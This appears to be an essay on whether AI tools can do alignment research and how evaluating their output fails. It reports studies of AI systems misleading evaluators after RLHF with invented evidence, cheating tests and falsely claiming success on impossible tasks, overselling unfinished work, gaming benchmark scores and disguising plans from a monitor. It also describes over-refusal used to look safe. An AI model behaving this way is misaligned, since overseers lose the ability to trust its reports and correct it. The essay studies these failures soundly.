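Carlsmith similarly classifies research by what people can use to evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users, and a laboratory can measure whether it has succeeded. Other work is like normal science, such as biology or physics, where researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. He includes mathematics in this category because people are good at checking it. The third kind is conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods help much and people have to rely on thinking and arguing. His examples outside AI are philosophy and predicting the distant future.

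A general argument about how a superintelligence would behave is conceptual research in this sense until somebody finds a way to test it, which may happen as AI improves. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now run experiments on several ideas about deceptive AI that were once only theoretical. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research here because it made predictions that people could test.

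He is fairly optimistic about using AI for measurable improvements and normal science. People have a good record of judging both, and alignment researchers have some advantages over other scientists. They can inspect and alter any part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed, whereas neuroscientists have only limited access to a living brain. Companies also have a financial incentive to solve the problem, because those that want AI to do biology or develop products must learn to tell good output from bad. He is much less confident about conceptual research, where disagreements often last for centuries.

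The example of a lie detector that responds to awkward phrasing involves all three kinds of work. Raising its score on the original statements makes a number go up. Testing whether it responds to falsehood or to phrasing is normal science. Judging whether it would work on a far more capable model that nobody has built is, for now, conceptual work. A laboratory could do the first two very well and still get the third wrong.

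A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. The commenter had been looking up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, and found some sources giving about one millisecond and others about ten. Repeating the experiments would have produced the same two figures, so resolving the disagreement required someone to notice that one experiment wasn't measuring what it was supposed to measure. According to the commenter, the shorter figure measured how quickly the chemicals left the gap between the cells. The people who reported it had assumed that the cells were reabsorbing the chemicals, but most of the chemicals were drifting away.

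Carlsmith agreed that normal science involves this sort of thinking, but said that his categories were about checking. Once a person or an AI suggests that the chemicals are drifting away, scientists can probably test it. The commenter replied that this works only if somebody makes the suggestion. A researcher can usually verify an AI's claim that an analysis has overlooked something, but can't verify that nothing is missing when the AI says the analysis looks fine.

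I think both are right, which leaves Carlsmith's optimism intact for the claims people test and weakens it for the claims they don't think to test. -

Experiments also help a field settle its arguments. Another commenter pointed out that when some geologists wouldn't accept plate tectonics, its supporters could keep collecting evidence until the doubters gave in. Supporters of a correct philosophical argument can't do this, so bad ideas survive for much longer. In a tool period, a researcher who spotted a conceptual error would therefore find it hard to persuade everyone else before they built on it.

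### What more output does

Suppose, for illustration, that tools produce 1,000 alignment results, of which 100 are correct, and that reviewers accept 90 per cent of the correct results and 20 per cent of the mistaken ones. The reviewers catch four out of five mistakes, but they still accept 180 mistaken results along with 90 correct ones, so only a third of the results they accept are correct.

If *p* is the share of all results that are correct, *a* the share of correct results that reviewers accept, and *f* the false acceptance rate, then:

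share of accepted results that are correct = *ap* / (*ap* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table shows what happens when these numbers change.

| Correct results out of 1,000 | Correct results that reviewers accept | False acceptance rate | Correct accepted | Mistaken accepted | Share of accepted results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 20% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 100 | 90% | 40% | 90 | 360 | 20% |
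| 500 | 90% | 20% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 100 | 50% | 2% | 50 | 18 | 74% |

Better tools help a great deal. If half of the original results are correct, 82 per cent of what the same reviewers accept will be correct. Reviewers who start with only 100 correct results would have to cut their false acceptance rate to about 1 per cent for 90 per cent of what they accept to be correct.

More output does not help in the same way. If the tools produce 10,000 results of the same quality, equally accurate reviewers will accept 900 correct results and 1,800 mistaken ones. A third of the accepted results are still correct, but there are ten times as many errors for later work to build on. Reviewers will probably be less accurate, though. Bowkis and colleagues expect large volumes of AI research to put reviewers under pressure to hurry. If that doubles the false acceptance rate to 40 per cent, reviewers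 will accept 3,600 mistaken results.

Reviewers could be stricter, as in the last row of the table, but they would reject half of the good work. Leike thought this was the better mistake because a laboratory can use more computing power to replace the good proposals that reviewers reject. With 2,000 results instead of 1,000, the strict reviewers would accept 100 correct results and only 36 mistaken ones. This works if they reject good proposals roughly at random, but if they reject the right idea because it is unfamiliar, they may reject it every time a tool suggests it.

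Nobody knows the false acceptance rate for the questions that matter most. To measure it, people need a set of results they know are mistaken, and they are bad at identifying mistaken results on hard-to-supervise tasks.

### Whether evaluation is becoming the bottleneck

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) suggests that evaluation could replace generation as the main bottleneck in alignment research. The company published it after AI agents had beaten two of its researchers on a single, unusually well-defined problem. It reasoned that agents may lack a good researcher's sense of which ideas are promising but can make up for this by trying a huge number of them. People would then spend most of their effort checking that the experiments were sound.

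This can be true of alignment research in general only if the huge number of ideas includes good ones. If none of 10,000 proposals would work, people are still short of good ideas, and perfect reviewers would only discover that sooner. The prediction would also fail if checking became as easy as producing, for instance because researchers found clear tests for questions that are now vague. Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems are not as neat as the one it chose, and Leike made the same point on X, adding that evaluating most alignment research takes research taste. So agents can apparently generate ideas without good judgement, but choosing among those ideas may still require it.

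A laboratory could test the prediction by adding reviewers to one project and ideas to another, then comparing how many more results survive later experiments in each. If adding reviewers helps more, evaluation is the bottleneck. The comparison would work only for results that later experiments can settle, so it would be least informative about conceptual research.

The prediction is also about agents, which run their own experiments. In a tool period, a model could suggest 10,000 ideas in an afternoon, but people would have to run most of the experiments. That would probably slow research down and give reviewers more time for each result. It would also tempt people to choose ideas by how convincing they sound, since they couldn't test them all.

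## How errors become convincing to the people who check them

When people choose research by how convincing it looks, they reject the errors they can see, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they can't. Suppose a tool drafts 100 mistaken alignment proposals. Sixty have familiar flaws, such as a missing control group, and reviewers accept 10 per cent of these. The other 40 have flaws that reviewers rarely think to look for, and reviewers accept 90 per cent of these. Reviewers therefore accept 42 mistaken proposals, of which 36, or 86 per cent, have unfamiliar flaws, compared with 40 per cent of the proposals the tool drafted.

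Now suppose the developers also train the tool on the reviewers' verdicts, so that it produces more work like what the reviewers accepted. If its next mistakes have the same mix of flaws as the accepted ones, the same reviewers will accept 79 per cent of them instead of 42. After another round of training, they will accept 89 per cent. The reviewers are as careful as before, but the tool now makes few of the mistakes they know how to catch. The training may well reduce the total number of mistakes, which is the reason for doing it, but those that remain are harder to find.

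Training makes a tool more likely to produce outputs like those that people approved, and people approve a mistake they don't notice as readily as a correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure. It can make errors convincing even if the tool doesn't intend anything or represent the reviewers. Human researchers are under this pressure too, since they need to satisfy referees and employers, but training on human feedback applies it much more strongly.

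### How much of the apparent quality is real

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let Q be the true quality of a proposal and E the error a reviewer makes in judging it. The apparent quality is then S = Q + E. Assume that Q and E are independent, that both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and that both are centred on zero, so that a score of zero means an average proposal. If a proposal has apparent quality *s*, its expected true quality is

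expected Q, given S = *s*: *s* × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

Here var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The formula follows from the usual rule for normal variables that the best prediction of Q from S is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of Q and S divided by the variance of S. Because Q and E are independent, the covariance is var(Q), and the variance of S is var(Q) + var(E).

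If true quality Q and the reviewer's error E have equal variances, half of the apparent quality is real. If E has three times the standard deviation of Q, its variance is nine times as large, and only a tenth is real. A proposal that looks ten points better than average will then be one point better on average, and the other nine points come from the reviewer's error.

The table applies this to a case where a tool drafts many proposals and people pick the one that looks best. The figures are averages, and one point is one standard deviation of true quality.

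| Proposals drafted | Best-looking proposal when E has the same spread as Q | Best-looking proposal when E has three times the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | looks 2.2, is 1.1 | looks 4.9, is 0.5 |
| 1,000 | looks 4.6, is 2.3 | looks 10.3, is 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | looks 6.9, is 3.4 | looks 15.4, is 1.5 |

Leike wondered what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. Suppose the ideas' true quality and reviewers' errors are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of one point and three points. The idea that reviewers rated highest would then score about 15.4 points above average, but its true quality would be only about 1.5 points above average. A reviewer who made no errors could expect to find an idea that good among just ten.

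Choosing by appearance still helps in this model, because the true quality of the chosen proposal rises as the tool drafts more of them. The danger is that the chosen proposal scores 15.4 when its true quality is 1.5. If a design needs a true quality of 5 to be safe, people who take the score at face value will build an unsafe one. They could discount the score if they knew how large their own errors tend to be, but on hard-to-supervise tasks they have no good way to find out.

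The model is too generous if enormous reviewer errors, though occasional, are much more common than the bell curve allows, while excellent proposals stay rare. The expected quality of the most impressive proposals can then fall back towards average. The model is also too generous if reviewers mark down correct ideas for being unfamiliar. But a laboratory can reduce E by averaging several opinions. Five reviewers with independent errors would cut the variance of E from nine times that of Q to 1.8 times, raising the real share from 10 to 36 per cent.

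### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training chatbots. People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

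The researchers used two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the other, the model wrote a program, and the evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it and write tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the code. They paid evaluators more for correct judgements and did not tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

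For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two sources of ratings, people's judgements of arguments on the same kind of question and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests.

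People approved of the models' work more often after training, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more correct. The evaluators became worse at judging it in all three set-ups:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
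| Questions, ratings from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column of percentages gives the false acceptance rate. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first set-up, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

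The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

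Wen and colleagues also found that after RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their fallacies subtler. Before RLHF, the model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

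After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set, but it was neatly organised and the evaluator easily found the error.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the work improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. So errors become convincing through training on a reward that has the same weaknesses as the people checking the work, not through training in general.

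They also tried a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar method had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. But their detector did little better than guessing on errors that arose from ordinary RLHF. A laboratory that tests its detectors only on deliberate deception could therefore badly misjudge how well they catch unintended errors.

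The experiment is a limited guide to how people would review alignment research. The models were small even in 2024 and are now long out of date. Evaluators had three minutes, which is not enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas reviewers of an important safety result could take weeks. A model rewarded for passing two simple tests will naturally learn to pass simple tests, though Wen and colleagues found that this reward matched evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as evaluators' verdicts matched each other. But the models were answering questions and writing programs on request, which is how people would use tool AI, so the result applies to a tool period more directly than most recent evidence does.

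### Tasks that cannot be done

More recent evidence comes from AI agents, and much of it concerns what they do when they cannot succeed honestly. Developers give a model a programming task that is impossible as stated and see whether it admits failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of such cases by default. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post about Anthropic's safety report on the model, says the two previous Opus models had the same default rate. Opus 4.7 did better than they did only when told not to cheat, which reduced its rate to 12.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

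OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 includes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of attempts, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deceptive actions in its other tests of whether the model would covertly mislead people. The increase on this one task doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is more deceptive in general than the earlier models.

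The rates are much lower in ordinary work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's examples of such behaviour include making up research results. The news site Forkast describes a case in which the model edited a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* also states that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended in agentic coding. That last problem should matter less with a tool that can't act, but such a tool can still invent results just as easily.

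It isn't clear which of these rates is the better guide to alignment research. Most work in a research programme is routine, and at a rate of one serious problem in 400 tasks, 10,000 tasks would produce 25. But a tool asked how to align a superintelligence may be unable to do the task, in which case its behaviour on impossible tasks is more relevant than its average behaviour. Developers can recognise a false claim of success in their tests because they made the task impossible themselves, but alignment researchers wouldn't know whether their task was possible.

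### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt describes a milder and more common version of the problem in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). In his experience, AI systems oversell their work, play down its problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. He sees this mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. He thinks models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where checking is hard.

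In one case he asked a model to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because they still tested the old code. The model described its approach as "additive", which made the missing work sound like a design choice.

In another, Greenblatt had AI systems build a set of questions that should each take several steps of reasoning to answer. The questions gave away the answer to an intermediate step, which defeated the purpose. When he asked to see some examples, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. It identified the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

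This second case could easily happen with a passive tool. Asking the model directly what is wrong with the work takes little effort, but it only helps when the model can recognise the flaw. Greenblatt found that the same approach often worked for unfinished tasks. When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, the model usually said that it hadn't.

Greenblatt also had separate copies of a model review the work. These reviewers helped, but the write-ups sometimes persuaded them that a failed task had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what sort of cheating to look for. Their scores could be a surprisingly poor guide to progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating achieved less but looked better. In the simple model, those attempts had a low Q and a very high E, so choosing the attempt with the highest score would favour them.

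He suspects that developers reward work that looks successful on tasks they can't grade well, and that the models pick up a loose collection of habits as a result. He doesn't believe the models are pursuing a coherent hidden goal or deliberately sabotaging his work. If he is right, removing scheming would not solve this problem.

This is one researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often pushed to the limit of what they could do without supervision. He says typical programming work, with a person closely involved, would probably reveal fewer problems. But his account has some support from a reader who works at an AI laboratory and sometimes says that current models are pretty aligned. In a comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, this reader objected to the post's mood but not to any of its particular claims.

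Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that the problems he described will be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. But he thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, where experts often disagree. This would follow if models are selected for approval, since developers can train away only the faults that somebody notices. The tools would also become harder to judge, because people who no longer see obvious overselling may reasonably conclude that it has stopped.

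### Why reviewers miss what they miss

Reviewers have learnt what to look for mostly from human mistakes, but an AI tool can make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a test for scheming and saves it as scheming_test.py. If the model under test can see the file name, it can tell that it is being tested, and its good behaviour then reveals very little. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer would be unlikely to check for it. This leak is quick to fix once someone notices it, but others could be much harder to find, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for a person to see.

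A tool could also give an argument that nobody can follow. It might use concepts that people don't have, or rely on a pattern learned from more data than anyone could read. People who reject such an argument may give up a correct solution. If they accept it, they are relying on other evidence, such as the tool's past successes or the soundness of the steps they did understand. With only that evidence, they could not tell a correct argument from one with a mistake in the part they couldn't follow.

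These problems get worse as the number of results to check grows. Ten reviewers who each work 40 hours a week can spend four hours on each result if the tool produces 100 a week, but only 24 minutes if it produces 1,000. At that pace, the time limits in the experiment by Wen and colleagues look less artificial. A laboratory can allow more time for each result by leaving most of them unread, but it will probably choose to read those that look most promising.

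People who are short of time may also trust a machine's suggestion instead of checking it properly, a habit called automation bias. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers in a hurry will miss more mistakes, citing a 2012 systematic review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt in a medical informatics journal.

Reviewers can easily fall into the habit of accepting a tool's results without checking them, because the results are usually right. Suppose a tool is right 98 times out of 100. A reviewer who accepts everything will be right 98 per cent of the time. A careful reviewer who misjudges 5 per cent of both correct and mistaken results will be right only 95 per cent of the time, and will take much longer. But the careful reviewer lets through only one in twenty of the mistaken results, while the trusting one lets through all of them. If a single mistaken result could lead people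 to build a dangerous system, the careful reviewer is far more useful, despite making fewer correct decisions overall.

Errors also spread when researchers use a tool to design their measurements. At present, people usually choose the measure of success and AI tries to improve the score. Bowkis and colleagues expect that AI will eventually propose the measures too. A measure with a hidden flaw would then distort every later project that tried to improve it, including projects that passed careful review. A tool could cause this without running any experiments, because it can suggest a measure in a paragraph of text.

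### The standard of human research

Comparing AI research with perfect human research would be unfair. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by twelve researchers at AISI, criticises the methods people use to study whether AI systems scheme. It compares this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. But when he reviewed his videos of Nim with the trainers, he found that they had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's signing had convinced people who spent years with him, and they had noted down the most impressive combinations of signs without asking how often these would occur by chance.

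Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In a study of deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to some questions, and it did, which is hard to distinguish from simply following instructions.

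As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main research papers they cited as evidence of scheming had been formally peer reviewed. They also worry that the researchers form a small, close-knit community whose members are already concerned about dangerous AI and may see what they expect to see. They credit the field with sharing data and code, and stress that some of the work is good.

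The criticism covers only one part of alignment research, and it describes a bias towards finding danger. A laboratory that wants to release a model has a reason to be biased towards finding safety. But weak controls and striking anecdotes can support a false claim of safety just as well as a false alarm. A tool that learns from such papers may also leave out controls, and reviewers from the same field may not notice.

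AI could have a higher error rate than an ideal researcher and still improve on current practice. A tool that always suggested a control condition would have strengthened several of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticise. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains errors too, but they claim that errors in AI research will be harder to spot, so more could remain after review than in comparable human work.

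### Whether reviewers will learn

Reviewers may get better with practice, as Greenblatt did. He learned to ask direct questions, made the model work through a checklist before it stopped, and used fresh copies of the model to look for missing work. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training but didn't compare novice reviewers with practised ones, so their results can't rule out that people would have adapted.

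To learn from a mistake, reviewers need to discover it soon enough to use the lesson on similar work, and before anyone has built something dangerous on the result. Greenblatt's cases met these conditions because a program either works or it doesn't, and he found out which when he tried to use it.

Even then, reviewers may have to keep learning just to avoid falling behind. In the example at the start of this section, they accepted 42 per cent of the tool's original mistakes and would accept 79 per cent after one round of training. Suppose that, before the second round, somebody shows them every mistake they missed, and they learn to accept only 45 per cent of the unfamiliar flaws instead of 90. They would then accept 40 per cent of the new mistakes, almost the same share as at the start, despite being much more skilled. A new model may also need different checks. The thorough checklist that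 helped with Opus 4.5 seemed to make Opus 4.6 less productive, and Greenblatt had to replace it with a lighter one.

How quickly feedback arrives depends on the question. If a tool makes a mistake in the code for an experiment, people may find it the same afternoon. If it predicts how a lie detector will perform on the next model, they may have to wait months to find out, but they will know before they need to rely on the detector for anything more dangerous. If it claims that a method will control a superintelligence, the decisive feedback comes only after somebody has built one.

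A tool period gives slow feedback more time to arrive, which should make people better at reviewing the first two kinds of work. Researchers can also create feedback, for instance by planting errors in proposals and later telling reviewers which ones they missed. But they can plant only errors they have thought of, and the detector that did so well on deliberately flawed code was of little use on the flaws that ordinary training produced.

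## What experiments with automated alignment research have found

Between April and August 2026, researchers published three experiments in which AI agents carried out research projects and people checked the results. Two were about alignment and the third was about AI research more generally. They give some idea of which mistakes people catch and how, though some of what went wrong could only happen with an agent.

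### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, AI agents beat two of Anthropic's researchers on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this in which a weak model stands in for the people. The weak model labels examples, getting some wrong, and a stronger model learns from the labels. A good training method lets the stronger model outperform the weak one instead of copying its mistakes.

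Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot responses was better. The measure of success was performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on the true labels − teacher's accuracy)

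A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as good as one trained on the true labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained on the true labels would be right 80 per cent of the time. A method that gets the student to 70 per cent has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. In the example, 0.23 means the student is right 64.6 per cent of the time, and 0.97 means it is right 79.4 per cent of the time. The agents' work cost about 18,000 dollars.

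The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. The researchers were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could try anything and worked for many more hours. The agents could also submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and see the score each time. As Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, this means the test data partly determined which method was chosen, and a method chosen because it did best on one test will usually do a little worse on the next.

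They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on other subjects, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method reached 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's own guesses, which were much poorer for code. The 0.94 is good evidence that the agents had found a real method rather than a quirk of the chat data. But anyone who had tested the second method only on chat and mathematics would have wrongly expected it to work on code.

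### The trial on a production model

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system. The method first asks the untrained student to choose between the two responses, using several prompts and both orders, and records how strongly it favors each one. It combines these preferences with the teacher's labels to estimate how likely each label is to be right. The student then trains on these estimates, and its new answers help improve them.

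The gain on Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that their method of eliciting these preferences was too simple, so a better method might still work.

Published accounts differ on which method failed in the production trial. In the research post, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call it "one of" the agents' top-performing ideas and give its score on the chat task as 0.78. In its news post, Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method". The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated this, saying that the "winning method" had made no significant difference in production. A method that scored 0.78 can't be the one that scored 0.97. If the more detailed research post is right, the trial is evidence against one good method, and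 nobody yet knows how the best one would do on a production model.

This error makes automated research look worse than the evidence warrants, so it is unlikely to lead anyone to build something dangerous. But it arose from a single change of wording between two posts from the same company, and a news outlet repeated it. An error that made the research look better than the evidence warrants could spread in the same way.

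### Solving the test instead of the problem

Some of the agents' high scores came from shortcuts. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also learned to tell which AI model had written a program, since some models were right more often than others. These methods produce correct labels but don't show how a weak teacher can supervise a strong student, which was the purpose of the experiment.

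Other shortcuts exploited the scoring. An agent could train the same model many times with different random starting points and keep the version that happened to score highest. It could also change a single prediction and work out the true answer from whether the score went up or down.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the shortcut entries. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

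The researchers had set aside test questions that differed from the training questions, such as harder programming problems. Shortcuts in mathematics and code still worked on these questions because the same patterns held in them. To find such a shortcut, someone has to look at how the method works or try it on a completely different dataset.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who include Leike, say they spend far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would proposing solutions themselves. This supports Leike's view that checking is easier than producing, at least for a problem with a clear score. The researchers also expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually propose ideas that are hard to verify.

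### Ten faults and several tests for each

In the August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used more tests and gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten faults to fix in small open models. The faults included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, revealing private information and answering confidently without knowing the answer. For each fault, a team of five agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them for up to 48 hours.

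Each fault had between three and five public benchmarks, whose test questions the agents never saw. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before training) / (perfect score − score before training)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark results, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If a method closes 81 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 1 per cent on another, the ordinary average is 41 per cent but the geometric mean is 9 per cent. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, it scores zero overall.

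Anthropic found that the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the untrained models in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool that has one AI model invent situations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

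For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison.

The size of the agents' lead also depends on which methods are compared. On deception, six researchers' proposals closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85 per cent over several runs. Yet Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Both shared the core idea of training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

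### What fewer tests would have missed

Chen and colleagues also showed that results on a single benchmark can be misleading. They had a team work on reducing prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, and scored the team on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2 per cent on one and widened it by 12 per cent on the other. Three teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, each improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was about zero.

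Another trial used a 32-billion-parameter model and scored ten kinds of unsafe behaviour together. The submission with the highest safety score reached 48 on the combined scale, compared with 22 for the best one the researchers accepted. They rejected the higher-scoring submission because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 submissions they rejected, 69 had this fault. They checked for it because they knew that refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. A reviewer who hadn't thought of that would have chosen the rejected submission and believed it was more than twice as good as the best accepted one.

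The checks did miss one side effect, a decline in how well the models followed instructions. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", and the researchers did reject methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. But in an appendix to the paper, Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, because the check only detects drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. They acknowledge that it can rule out a collapse but not a smaller decline. If training had no real effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. Some runs started from the same model, so the results aren't fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

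In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, close to the 72 per cent closed by the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve its score on Petri, the same audit used to measure this result. Petri was a better test in the main experiments, where nobody used it to choose the methods.

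The main experiments also give a reason to be careful with a score that someone has been optimising. The researchers audited four of the deception methods, ranging from the worst to the best on the benchmarks, and one from the middle of the ranking did about as well in the audit as the best. Four methods are too few to establish a trend, but higher benchmark scores may at some point stop making a model safer.

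### Cheating and its detection

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' work, including their written reasoning, to look for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent had imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, or disguised a forbidden plan when submitting it to the AI reviewer for approval. None of the methods that the researchers reported as the best for each fault came from a confirmed case of cheating.

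Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. The true rate of cheating was about 3 per cent if the monitor catches 80 per cent of cases, and about 12 per cent if it catches only 20 per cent. Neither figure includes honest mistakes, which the monitor wasn't meant to detect and which matter more than cheating in a tool period.

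Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that people can measure with benchmarks or automated audits. They say the results may not carry over to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research, and that some faults are so new or rare that no benchmark for them exists. A second version of the study, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In it, they write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human," decides whether a fix works. The paper's wording, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", is better because fallible humans choose the benchmarks, and the trials with a single benchmark show how much the results depend on that choice.

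### Research questions without a score

The third experiment gave agents questions that no benchmark could settle. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. Claude Opus 4.8 agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

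They rejected both, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. The agents went wrong mostly in choosing evidence and drawing conclusions from it.

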